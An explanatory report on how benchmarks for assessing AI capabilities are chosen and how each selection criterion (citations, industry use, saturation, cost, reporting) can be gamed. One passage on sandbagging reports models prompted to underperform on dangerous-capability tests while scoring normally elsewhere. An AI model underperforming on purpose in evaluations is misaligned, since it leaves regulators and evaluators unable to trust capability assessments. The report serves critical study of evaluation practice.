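# Criteria for choosing benchmarks to assess AI capabilities, and how each criterion can be gamed

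## What a benchmark is, who has to choose one, and what gaming means

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a horizontal groove that held a level support for a surveyor's rod and served as the reference point for measuring heights (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). The tasks in an AI benchmark may be school arithmetic, graduate chemistry problems or bugs in real software that the model has to fix. Companies publish the scores when they launch a model, journalists repeat them, and under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which models carry extra legal duties.

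Nobody can run every benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites one review that covered 445 benchmarks for language models alone. Anyone assessing a model's capabilities must therefore first choose which ones to use, and that choice can affect the conclusion.

### One question and its answer key

GSM8K is a collection of school arithmetic word problems. In one of them, Marin and a neighbour, Nancy, each eat 4 apples a day, and the model has to give their total for 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the answer key gives 150. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, trace the error to the reference solution, which in effect counts Nancy as eating one apple a day. In the multiple-choice version they examined, 240 is not among the options.

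They found the item by collecting 114 models' answers to about 21,000 questions and looking for questions on which stronger models matched the answer key less often than weaker ones did. That pattern usually means the key is wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong key.

A model's score on such a benchmark is normally the percentage of questions on which its answer matches the key. Here, a model gains the point for answering 150 but not for the correct answer, 240. The ceiling, or highest score a model can attain, is nominally 100%, but a model that makes no arithmetic mistakes scores 99% on a set of 100 questions with one wrong key like this. Larger and more famous benchmarks have faulty questions too. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, contain errors. Some of those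 errors are unclear wording or a second right answer, where a well-informed model may still match the key by luck, so the real ceiling is between about 93.5% and 100%.

Few people would judge a model on a single benchmark, such as school arithmetic. A set of benchmarks that stands for capability as a whole is called a basket. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest a basket of six in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. Four of the six are MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU with ten answer options per question; GPQA-diamond, whose questions can take a human expert more than half an hour; the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems; and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The other two are a subset of SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs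 real software, and a subset of MLE-bench, where it does machine-learning engineering.

### Who chooses, and for what

In this report, a selector is whoever decides which benchmarks count. The most visible selectors are providers, the companies that develop models and offer them to others. A provider chooses the benchmarks for the results table in its own launch announcement, and it has many to choose from. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed releases from six large developers over the year to October 2026 and found 39 that reported at least one public coding benchmark. Together, those 39 releases used 26 different public coding benchmarks.

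Providers' choices also influence which benchmarks researchers study. To decide which tests to audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took the headline tables of five recent releases, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and kept each benchmark that at least two of the five reports cited. It assumed that a test several developers pick independently carries real weight as evidence of capability. This seems a reasonable way to find influential tests, but it means that researchers with no model to sell took their shortlist from companies selling models.

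Index makers want a ranking. A capability index is a single number computed from scores on many benchmarks, and its maker has to choose which tests and which results to include. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on one scale, left out results from agent software that developers built around models specifically for SWE-bench Verified, because a system heavily tuned for one test would get an unrepresentative estimate of its ability. A little over half of the models in its data count as "notable" under the criteria of Epoch AI, a research group, and Epoch's staff can use their discretion in applying one of those criteria.

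Evaluators, such as government institutes and independent testing firms, usually start from a particular concern or use. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the United States and Japan, advises them to settle the purpose first, such as comparing models or assessing how far one could help with cyberattacks. They should then survey public benchmarks and check what each one measures, its difficulty, its quality, the risk that models have already seen the questions, and its cost. Near the end, they should consider whether others have used the benchmark, since that can help them check their own results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice for a January 2026 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, follows the same order, listing objectives and benchmark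 selection as the first of three groups of practices.

A regulator has a harder job than any of these, because its list must work for every provider, including those that would rather not meet the threshold. The JRC study addresses that case. Its editors note that it gives its authors' opinion and does not represent the Commission's position.

### The five criteria in the JRC report

Hobbhahn and colleagues list five criteria for admitting a benchmark to the basket. Most come with a rule of thumb, and most leave some judgement to the responsible authority.

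| Criterion | What it requires | Rule of thumb | What the authority decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| General acceptance | The field recognises the benchmark | More than 100 citations, for example; or leading companies use it in their own model comparisons; or it measures general capabilities rather than specific failures or tendencies | Whether the criterion is needed, and when a benchmark meets it |
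| Generality | The benchmark measures general capabilities, or adds a skill that the rest of the basket misses | No number | Nothing specific |
| No saturation | Scores still separate the best models | Fails if the three most capable models are within 1 percentage point of the ceiling | Whether to lower the ceiling, for example because of wrong answer keys |
| Public availability | Providers who test their own models can obtain every question and answer | Full data in a common format, with more than online access | Which formats are easy enough to use; whether to add a hidden test set |
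| Cost | Running the benchmark is affordable | Too expensive above about $1,000 in fees for a comparable model, or three days of one skilled person's work | What counts as too expensive; which subset to run instead |

The saturation rule is the most exact of the criteria. On a test scored from 0 to 100, a benchmark fails once the top three models all reach 99. If the authority decides that errors in the answer key have lowered the highest achievable score to 95, the threshold drops to 94. The first two criteria overlap because measuring general capabilities is a sign of acceptance and also what generality means. The fourth requires public data but makes an exception for a hidden test set, whose questions the authority keeps from providers. Such a set could expose a model that does well only on questions it has seen.

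Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that the signs of general acceptance "can be arbitrary and prone to cherry-picking", so they say the body that selects the benchmarks should have the final say. Cherry-picking here means choosing benchmarks or results because they favour a conclusion that someone already wants. They also recommend reviewing the basket every six months to remove saturated benchmarks and add others. The selector therefore faces the same choice, and the same pressure from interested parties, twice a year.

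### Three kinds of gaming

Gaming means changing a score, or the choice of benchmark, without the matching change in capability.

The familiar kind of gaming is raising a score. A provider can train a model on the test questions, or report only the best of many attempts. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the results for the company's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft treat this as an admission of manipulation. Each score may have been real for some version of the model, but a reader of the results table would have credited one model with the best results of several.

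Scores can also rise through contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data or available to it during the test. Wrong answer keys can help reveal contamination, because a model that hasn't been exposed to them is less likely to match them. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model that grades other models' answers) agreed 78% of the time with keys they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. They could not tell from the answers alone whether the benchmark had entered the training data by accident or the developers had tuned the model too closely to it. Outsiders often cannot tell, which is a good reason to define gaming by its effect rather than its motive.

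A provider has reason to lower a model's score when a high score would bring obligations. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe two ways to do it. A provider might weaken the model, either generally or only on the benchmark that would lower its total score most. Or it might leave the model unchanged and test it with poor elicitation, meaning prompts, tools, attempts and computing time that don't draw out its best performance. Sandbagging can be limited to particular capabilities. In a 2024 experiment that Eriksson and colleagues describe, van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models still did as well on tests of harmless ones. Whether a provider tries to raise or lower a score depends on who will read it, since the same provider may want a high score for advertising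 and a low one for a regulator.

Influencing which benchmarks people choose is harder to detect, since every individual score can be accurate. The simplest way to do it is to leave a test out. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came with no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a mathematics test, although Indian models have their strongest results on those two tests. The omission can be innocent, because leading models score near the top of both tests and another score would tell readers little. But a developer can also omit a test to save money or to compare better with rivals, and readers can't tell the reason from a blank cell in a table.

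A provider can go further and help create a benchmark. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from experts. Branford and Kraft report that the two organisations agreed to keep the partnership quiet until OpenAI released its o3 model, which it had advertised partly on its FrontierMath result, and that OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them, but readers of the announcement could not know that the company had paid for the test it was citing.

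### Goodhart's law and its limits

The usual explanation for gaming is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after certain monetary measures that central banks had adopted as targets stopped working as guides. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) gives Marilyn Strathern's popular 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

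A benchmark score is informative as long as it correlates with the ability the test's designers meant to measure. That correlation weakens once developers work on the score itself. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) gives three examples: training on public data that includes the test items, selective reporting, and tuning a model to its raters' tastes.

How much damage follows depends on the kind of error in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works this out in a very simple model:

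M = G + ξ

Here M is the measure, G is the goal people care about, and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare, and picking the candidates with the highest M does little harm. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge discrepancies are common enough to dominate the top of the list, and among the highest values of M, a higher M goes with a *lower* G. A few errors in an answer key resemble the mild case, while a leaked answer sheet is more like the severe one because it can lift even a weak model to the top. This second analogy is loose because percentage scores are capped, unlike values drawn from a power law.

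There is also evidence that benchmarks remain useful despite a good deal of targeting. *Position* (2025), a paper that otherwise objects to testing AI with human exams, endorses the researcher Moritz Hardt's argument that model rankings often stay stable from one dataset or task to another. However, this argument applies only to models with the same training data on a set of related tasks, and competing commercial models are trained on different data.

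Trying to raise a score is not always gaming. It depends on whether the capability improves too. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) showed that simple tricks could bring near-perfect scores on some measures of how well a model explains its answers, without improving the explanations. Yet the same paper argues that a benchmark should encourage people to improve its metric within the rules. Lower error rates on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising images, took real advances in computer vision.

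Goodhart's law doesn't cover a poor choice that nobody has tried to exploit. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, argued that many things besides real superiority can make a method look best without anyone cheating. The JRC thresholds raise the same concern. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer 100 citations as an example but give no argument for preferring it to 50 or 500. A regulator acting in good faith might end up with a different basket under each number. So "arbitrary" and "prone to cherry-picking" are separate complaints. A threshold of 100 citations is arbitrary but hard to cherry-pick if an authority fixes it before anyone has seen the candidates. Both complaints apply if the authority chooses 100 afterwards to let in a benchmark it already favours.

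## General acceptance measured by citations

To count a paper's citations, a database collects other papers, extracts their reference lists and matches each reference to a record it already holds. The total is the number of documents that list the paper at least once. A benchmark's citation count is the total for the paper that introduced it, and Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest "more than 100" as a possible sign of general acceptance.

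Databases give different citation totals because they collect different documents. Google Scholar indexes almost anything it finds online that resembles a research article, including preprints (papers posted before peer review). Scopus, a commercial database, covers only journals that an independent board has selected. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, compared the two for a handful of ordinary researchers and found 43% fewer citations on average in Scopus. At that rate, a benchmark paper with 170 citations in Google Scholar would have about 97 in Scopus, so it would pass the bar only in Google Scholar. The gap may well be wider for AI, where so much work appears as preprints. Hobbhahn and colleagues don't name a database for the rule or for their own figures.

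### What a citation leaves out

A citation count doesn't show why people cited a paper. One researcher runs a new model on MMLU and reports the score, another lists MMLU among earlier tests without running it, and a third finds mistakes in the answer key. Each adds one to MMLU's citation count, so even *Are We Done with MMLU?*, which reported how many questions were faulty, made MMLU look slightly more accepted.

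Some of the citations credited to a benchmark have nothing to do with it. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for brain-inspired computing, uses citations as a proxy for use, but warns that a dataset may be a side product of the paper that introduced it, and people may cite the paper for something else. This applies to HumanEval, because the 2021 paper that introduced it also presented Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and citations for Codex also raise HumanEval's count.

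Other tests have no paper to cite. *LAND* could match only 386 of its 423 datasets to an academic publication. In the JRC basket, the reference for SWE-bench Verified is an announcement on OpenAI's website. Hobbhahn and colleagues give no citation count for either SWE-bench Verified or MLE-bench. They include both so that the basket tests models that act as agents, a reason based on coverage rather than acceptance.

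### What the bar of 100 does

Hobbhahn and colleagues give these citation counts, as of July 2025, for the question-and-answer and short coding tests: 5,561 for HumanEval, 4,828 for the original MMLU, 2,411 for MATH, 823 for GPQA and 516 for MMLU-Pro. All five have more than five times the required 100 citations, so that threshold doesn't separate them. Raising it to 600 would exclude MMLU-Pro, and raising it to 1,000 would also exclude GPQA, leaving HumanEval, MMLU and MATH.

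A stricter version of Hobbhahn and colleagues' citation rule would remove GPQA, which they describe as the standard hard benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, which they chose over MMLU because MMLU has wrong labels and only four answer options per question. It would keep MMLU and HumanEval, even though they call it "plausible" that HumanEval, the most cited of the five, no longer separates the leading models.

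Age explains much of this, because a citation total can only grow. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) tracked how many papers used well-known datasets each year and found that use of ImageNet peaked in 2022. ImageNet's citation total has kept growing since then. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that more-cited benchmarks tend to be more saturated, though the link is no longer significant after controlling for age.

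The 100-citation bar excludes a new test for longer if the test is little known when it is released. MMLU-Pro came out in June 2024 and averaged about 40 citations a month over its first 13 months, a rate that would take it to 100 in about two and a half months. A specialised test cited a tenth as often would need about two years, or four of the six-monthly reviews that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend. Difficulty alone doesn't attract citations faster, so a very hard test from an unknown group may not reach 100 until newer models have replaced the ones it could have distinguished.

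A new benchmark can gain acceptance sooner if it carries a famous name. Hobbhahn and colleagues begin their case for MMLU-Pro by arguing that MMLU is the "canonical" benchmark and so clearly meets the criterion, and then recommend its successor. MMLU-Pro's own 516 citations would have been enough. But if a benchmark can inherit acceptance from its parent, anyone can game the criterion by writing new questions and adding a suffix to a famous name. Six of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied have MMLU in their names, including a version for Indian languages and a corrected version called MMLU-Redux. Subsets can also inherit acceptance, because citation counts cover whole benchmarks. The 823 citations are for all of GPQA, not just its "diamond" selection, and the 2,411 are for all five levels of MATH, although Hobbhahn and colleagues want only the hardest level and consider the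 other four probably saturated.

### Counting per year, or counting use

Dividing citation counts by age is one way to correct for older benchmarks' head start. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, found that benchmarks introduced after 2021 collect citations faster per month than older ones, so a yearly rate should help newer benchmarks. For the five JRC counts, however, it reduces HumanEval's lead over MMLU-Pro from nearly elevenfold to about threefold without changing the order of the five.

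Another fix is to count how often people run a benchmark. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository of AI evaluation results, lists the benchmarks with the most recorded runs. The order is almost completely different from the order by citations, and HumanEval, which is first by citations, is not in the top 25 by runs.

| Benchmark | Paper released | Citations, July 2025 | Citations per year since release | Recorded runs, 2026 |
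|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | July 2021 | 5,561 | about 1,390 | not in the top 25 (528 or fewer) |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 4,828 | about 1,000 | 2,844 |
| MATH | March 2021 | 2,411 | about 560 | 4,574 (level 5 only) |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 823 | about 490 | 4,662 |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 516 | about 480 | 4,574, plus 2,220 from a separate leaderboard |

It would be tempting to conclude that runs are the better measure, but the run counts have a suspicious feature.

 

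GPQA has exactly as many runs as IFEval, a test of following instructions, and MATH level 5 has exactly as many as MMLU-Pro. These identical totals suggest that one project ran a fixed set of tests on thousands of models. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which the model-hosting company Hugging Face used to run, included all four tests, so much of their apparent popularity probably comes from Hugging Face's choice of tests.

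A third method counts only published papers that ran the test. *DataFinder* (2023) approximates this with software that looks for dataset names in sections on experiments, results or evaluation and ignores passing mentions under "related work". This method would remove background mentions from every test's count, and would probably remove citations of the HumanEval paper that are really about Codex. It takes more work than looking up a citation count, and it still includes papers that run a test to show that it is broken.

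When a test is new, a small burst of citations, honest or not, counts for far more in a yearly rate than in a total. For example, a two-month-old test with 100 citations has a rate of 600 a year, which is higher than MATH's.

### Why attention gathers on a few tests

Researchers choose tests partly because other researchers chose them. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this for 2015 to 2020 with records from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and datasets. They grouped the papers by task, such as face recognition, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each task, the statistic economists use for income inequality:

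G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average use. A value of 0 means papers used every dataset equally. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples, so that 1 means papers used only one dataset. Suppose a field has four datasets, and papers use one of them 70 times and the others 10 times each. The corrected figure is 0.60, which was also the median across tasks in 2020. Using a statistical model, they estimated a rise of 0.113 since 2015, with a weaker trend in language processing.

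Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Koch and colleagues suggest a "Matthew effect", in which successful benchmarks and the elite institutions behind them gain more standing. Researchers also used popular datasets for tasks they weren't designed for. Only about 7% of image-generation papers evaluated on datasets made for that purpose. Popular datasets can also have serious faults. Two of the leading face-recognition datasets, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, were later retracted, the second over serious ethical violations.

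Later work finds the same concentration. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the top 10% of language datasets were used in as many papers as the other 90%. Cebrian and colleagues took the language-model benchmarks that a public registry listed in June 2025, scored them by citations and by stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, then divided each score among the authors' institutions. The Gini coefficient across institutions was 0.89, though they relied on a language model to guess the affiliations. The coefficient is close to the figure of over 0.80 that Koch and colleagues found for institutions, but it isn't comparable with the 0.60 for datasets within a task.

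Not every field concentrates on a few benchmarks. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined models for satellite and map data and found that 50 of 143 papers used none of the field's ten most popular benchmarks. The number of benchmarks appearing in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Requiring a minimum number of citations would make it hard for good benchmarks to qualify in such a field, because researchers haven't agreed on which ones to cite.

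### Bought, fake and self-serving citations

Citation counts have long been easy to inflate. In *The Google Scholar Experiment* (2013), Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas put false papers online, and Google Scholar counted the references in them as citations.

Ibrahim and colleagues created a fictional researcher at a fictional university, had ChatGPT write 20 articles under that name, and posted them on preprint servers. The articles cited only one another and some papers that didn't exist. Google Scholar credited the researcher with 380 citations. One server later deleted the articles, but their citations stayed in the count. The team then bought 50 citations for $300 from a company that also offered 100 for $500, and all 50 arrived within 40 days.

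At that price, going from no citations to the JRC threshold would cost $500, half the most that Hobbhahn and colleagues think a benchmark should cost to run. But this understates the difficulty, because the 50 purchased citations came from only five papers, each of which could cite many of the fictional author's articles at once. A benchmark's citations are counted for a single paper, and each citing document adds only one, however often it mentions the benchmark, so faking 100 citations would take 100 separate documents.

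Language models make those documents easy to write, and an industry is ready to publish them. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* cites an estimate that more than 400,000 articles over 20 years are suspected products of paper mills, businesses that fabricate research articles for customers. Some servers restrict who can post. The fictional researcher could not get an account on arXiv, where many AI papers first appear, because new users need an address at a credible institution or an endorsement from an existing user.

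Fake citations would be harder to detect for a benchmark than for a person. Ibrahim and colleagues propose an index that flags researchers whom many papers each cite many times. It would miss one hundred fake papers that each cite a benchmark once. Comparing citation databases might expose such papers. For the five suspicious researchers Ibrahim and colleagues studied, 96% of peak-year citations in Google Scholar were missing from Scopus.

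Self-citation can raise a test's citation count without any fraud. A company or large laboratory that creates a test will cite it in later papers, usually for good reason, and Ibrahim and colleagues concede that nobody can reliably separate necessary self-citations from strategic ones. This hardly matters for a test with 5,000 citations, but if a test has only 90, a few papers from its creators could decide whether it passes.

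None of these studies documents anyone buying or faking citations for an AI benchmark. Their evidence is about individual researchers, who gain jobs and promotions from high citation counts. A benchmark's creators have had less to gain so far, though a legal citation threshold would change that. A provider could then pay to push a test it likes over the threshold, but it would have no practical way to remove citations from a test it dislikes. To exclude that test, it would have to persuade the authority to choose a higher threshold or a stricter database.

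### The case for counting anyway

Citations are public, and anyone can check them in a minute for free. A regulator that relies on them can show its reasoning to a provider that objects, which is harder if it relies on an expert's sense of what the field respects.

A high citation count also means that many people have had a reason to look at the test. Koch and colleagues worry about concentration but consider some of it necessary and healthy, because a community has to work with a benchmark for a while to establish whether it is valid. Researchers went looking for errors in MMLU because it mattered, and an obscure test may have just as many that nobody has found.

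However, citation counts are weaker evidence of a benchmark's quality than inspection of the benchmark itself. For *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) spent more than 220 hours trying to run the code of 31 safety benchmarks for language models. Only 39% of the code repositories worked without changes. Benchmarks gained citations faster if they had prominent authors or code that ran straight away, but the measured quality of the code made no detectable difference. Users who have to repair the code may do so in different ways and get scores that can't be compared. After reviewing about 100 critical publications, Eriksson and colleagues likewise urge policymakers to question well-cited benchmarks.

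The defence therefore works best for a low citation threshold, which screens out tests that hardly anyone has examined. It gives an authority no reason to prefer a test with 5,561 citations to one with 516. Even a low threshold needs a named database, a fixed date and a rule that a successor test must qualify on its own paper's citations. Hobbhahn and colleagues specify none of these.

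## General acceptance measured by use in industry

The second sign of general acceptance that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest is whether companies generally use the benchmark to compare leading models. They don't say how many companies must use it, over what period or in which documents. The obvious place to look is the release report (the announcement, technical report or model card that a provider publishes with a new model). A selector could also check whether public indices list the benchmark, how often people download it, and how many users have starred its code on GitHub, which is roughly like bookmarking it publicly.

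### Counting release reports

Akhtar and colleagues read 61 documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They found 190 benchmarks in these documents and excluded any that appeared in fewer than five, to keep only tests in sustained use.

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well benchmarks reflect work inside organisations, provides a larger count. It draws on 267 documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, dated January 2023 to October 2026. Excluding human exams, leaderboards and internal tests with no public description, it found 166 benchmarks that at least two of the five companies had reported.

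One company can game a five-report rule because all five reports can be its own. The developers in *SLR-Eval* averaged 6.5 releases each in a year, so a developer that put its own new benchmark in every announcement could satisfy the rule alone within about a year. A two-company rule prevents this, but a developer can get around it if one rival cooperates.

Measuring a benchmark's adoption also requires deciding which tests count as the same benchmark. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* merged all the yearly editions of AIME, an American school mathematics contest, into one entry. That decision matters for the four Chinese models covered by *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026). None of their main results tables included the 2024 or 2025 edition. Two developers reported the 2026 edition, a third gave the older ones only for its base model (the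 version before the training that makes it an assistant), and the fourth used a different contest. AIME's adoption is therefore zero, two or three out of four, depending on which editions and results are counted.

### How far the indicators agree

Barres and colleagues also collected the 106 benchmarks listed on 8 October 2026 by two public indices, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub. Their third group was 321 benchmark papers that major conferences had selected for an award or a prominent presentation. They chose a fourth group for its organisational or game-like content, which brought the total to 997 different benchmarks.

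The overlap figures imply that 58 benchmarks were both in an index and in the reports of at least two companies. These make up 55% of the index list and 35% of the company list. Of the 321 conference benchmarks, 13 (4%) were on at least one industry list, and only three were on both.

The two industry indicators agree moderately with each other and hardly at all with recognition by researchers. Even the moderate agreement may overstate the support for these tests, because the two indicators aren't independent. An index maker needs scores for many models, and those are easiest to find for tests that providers already run. An authority would get very different lists depending on whether it took "generally accepted" to mean accepted by companies or by researchers.

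### Tests that providers write

OpenAI produced three of the six benchmarks in the JRC basket (HumanEval, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench), as well as GPT-4o, the model that Hobbhahn and colleagues use to illustrate where a regulator might set its threshold. There is no sign that OpenAI designed the tests with such a threshold in mind. Other companies also use them, and three of the four developers in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* reported SWE-bench Verified scores. But a company that writes a programming test decides which skills it measures, and those may well be the skills the company was already working on.

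A developer's benchmark can become standard without anyone judging it suitable. Eriksson and colleagues describe how developers often introduce a benchmark with a new model. If the model becomes popular, others cite and reuse the benchmark, even if its makers never expected it to become a standard. Eriksson and colleagues also note that many industry benchmarks focus on tasks with high potential economic rewards. A list of benchmarks based on release reports would have the same emphasis.

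*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* searched the main results tables of the four Chinese releases for seven tests of coding or of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) and found 20 of 28 possible entries. It also searched for seven tests of how well models use information in very long texts and found none. Yet the developer of GLM-5.1, one of the four, had run three of those long-text tests on a small trial model to justify a design choice. Release reports therefore show which tests companies advertise, which may differ from the ones they rely on.

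### Reading a missing score

A score can be missing, as the leading models' are on MMLU and MATH-500, even when the developer isn't hiding a result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* says that the omission may be strategic, but that the developer may also never have run the test, have run it without disclosing the result, or have considered it inapplicable.

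Those two tests alone would overstate the ability of Sarvam-105B, the strongest Indian model in the study. It scored 98.6 on MATH-500, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, it scored 11.2 with tools, against 64.7 for Claude Opus 5. Sarvam reported both kinds of test, but a developer that reported only the older ones would have seemed close to the leaders.

Developers can also be selective without omitting whole benchmarks. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that developers usually choose which rivals to include in a comparison, and often run the rivals' models themselves. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than a model's creators reported, though differences in harness, the software that runs the test, can also cause such gaps.

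A developer can also run only part of a benchmark. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) describes papers that did this without saying so, or without explaining how they chose the part. There are good reasons to use a subset, mainly cost, but the choice is easy to abuse. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026), which proposes a way to pick a small representative subset, warns that someone could adjust the method's settings afterwards to favour a particular model. It recommends fixing and publishing the settings before testing anything.

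### How much selection can change a ranking

The clearest measurement comes from time-series forecasting, which predicts quantities such as sales or traffic from their past values. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 common datasets, then looked for the small groups of datasets on which each method ranked highest.

Most studies reportedly give results on four datasets. Depending on which four are chosen, six of the 13 methods (46%) could come first and ten (77%) could finish in the top three. With three datasets, seven could come first and twelve could make the top three. With six, ten could still make the top three. A researcher can choose four datasets from 13 in 715 ways, and only one of those combinations has to put the preferred method first.

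One method, TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, but a favourable choice of six datasets could put it first. These figures show how much selection could change a ranking, not how often researchers deliberately cherry-pick. Roque and colleagues count even a random choice of a few unrepresentative datasets as cherry-picking.

Selecting datasets can also make a method with no merit look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with a method that discards the first quarter of every time series before comparing the rest. As expected, the method performed poorly across the whole archive, but it beat the standard method on every one of 20 carefully chosen datasets. A reader who saw only those 20 couldn't tell whether they were chosen before or after the results were known.

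In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani and colleagues re-ranked models using different subsets of the tasks in SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and found that the order changed with the subset. A field that settles on one set of tasks for convenience will favour the methods that do well on those tasks.

Large language models are probably harder to reorder as drastically, because their scores on different tests tend to rise together. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite work in which three underlying factors explained 97% of the variation in benchmark results. This correlation makes it difficult to present a weak model as the best, but it is much less of an obstacle to reordering the leading models, whose scores are close together.

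Among the best scores reported in the study of Indian models, Claude Opus 5 led on MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. GPT-5.6 led on GPQA-diamond and the earlier puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. Either model's developer could publish a table of accurate scores in which its own model came first on every benchmark.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted more than 54,000 English and Korean questions into categories and found that model rankings varied substantially between categories and changed with the proportion of questions from each. A benchmark's designer can therefore influence which model ranks first by choosing how many questions to include from each category.

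### Publishing the best of N

Providers can also choose which version of a model to publish results for. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R:

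P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the votes. A lead of 20 points means about 53%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 random contests from the site in early 2025 to find models that companies were testing privately. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. A provider could test many variants and release only the best, and the others' scores stayed unpublished. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

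Submitting several variants and keeping only the best result raises the expected score even if the variants are equally good. Suppose that every variant has a true rating of 1200, and that the limited number of votes gives each measured rating a standard error of 10 points. A provider that submits one variant can expect a score of 1200. If it submits ten, the highest score will, by chance, be about 1215 on average. The expected gain is the standard error multiplied by the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, where N is the number of variants.

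| Equal variants tested | Average maximum, in standard errors | Expected gain in points | Gain left after an equal number of new votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

The gain grows slowly with the number of variants. It shrinks with more votes per variant, because quadrupling the votes halves the standard error. The last column shows the gain after the chosen variant collects as many new votes as it had during testing. The new votes aren't biased, so they dilute the lucky votes from testing.

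Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the findings. It argued that the gap between the identical copies' scores was ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlapped. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a provider free to choose between the copies would have published the higher score, 1069.

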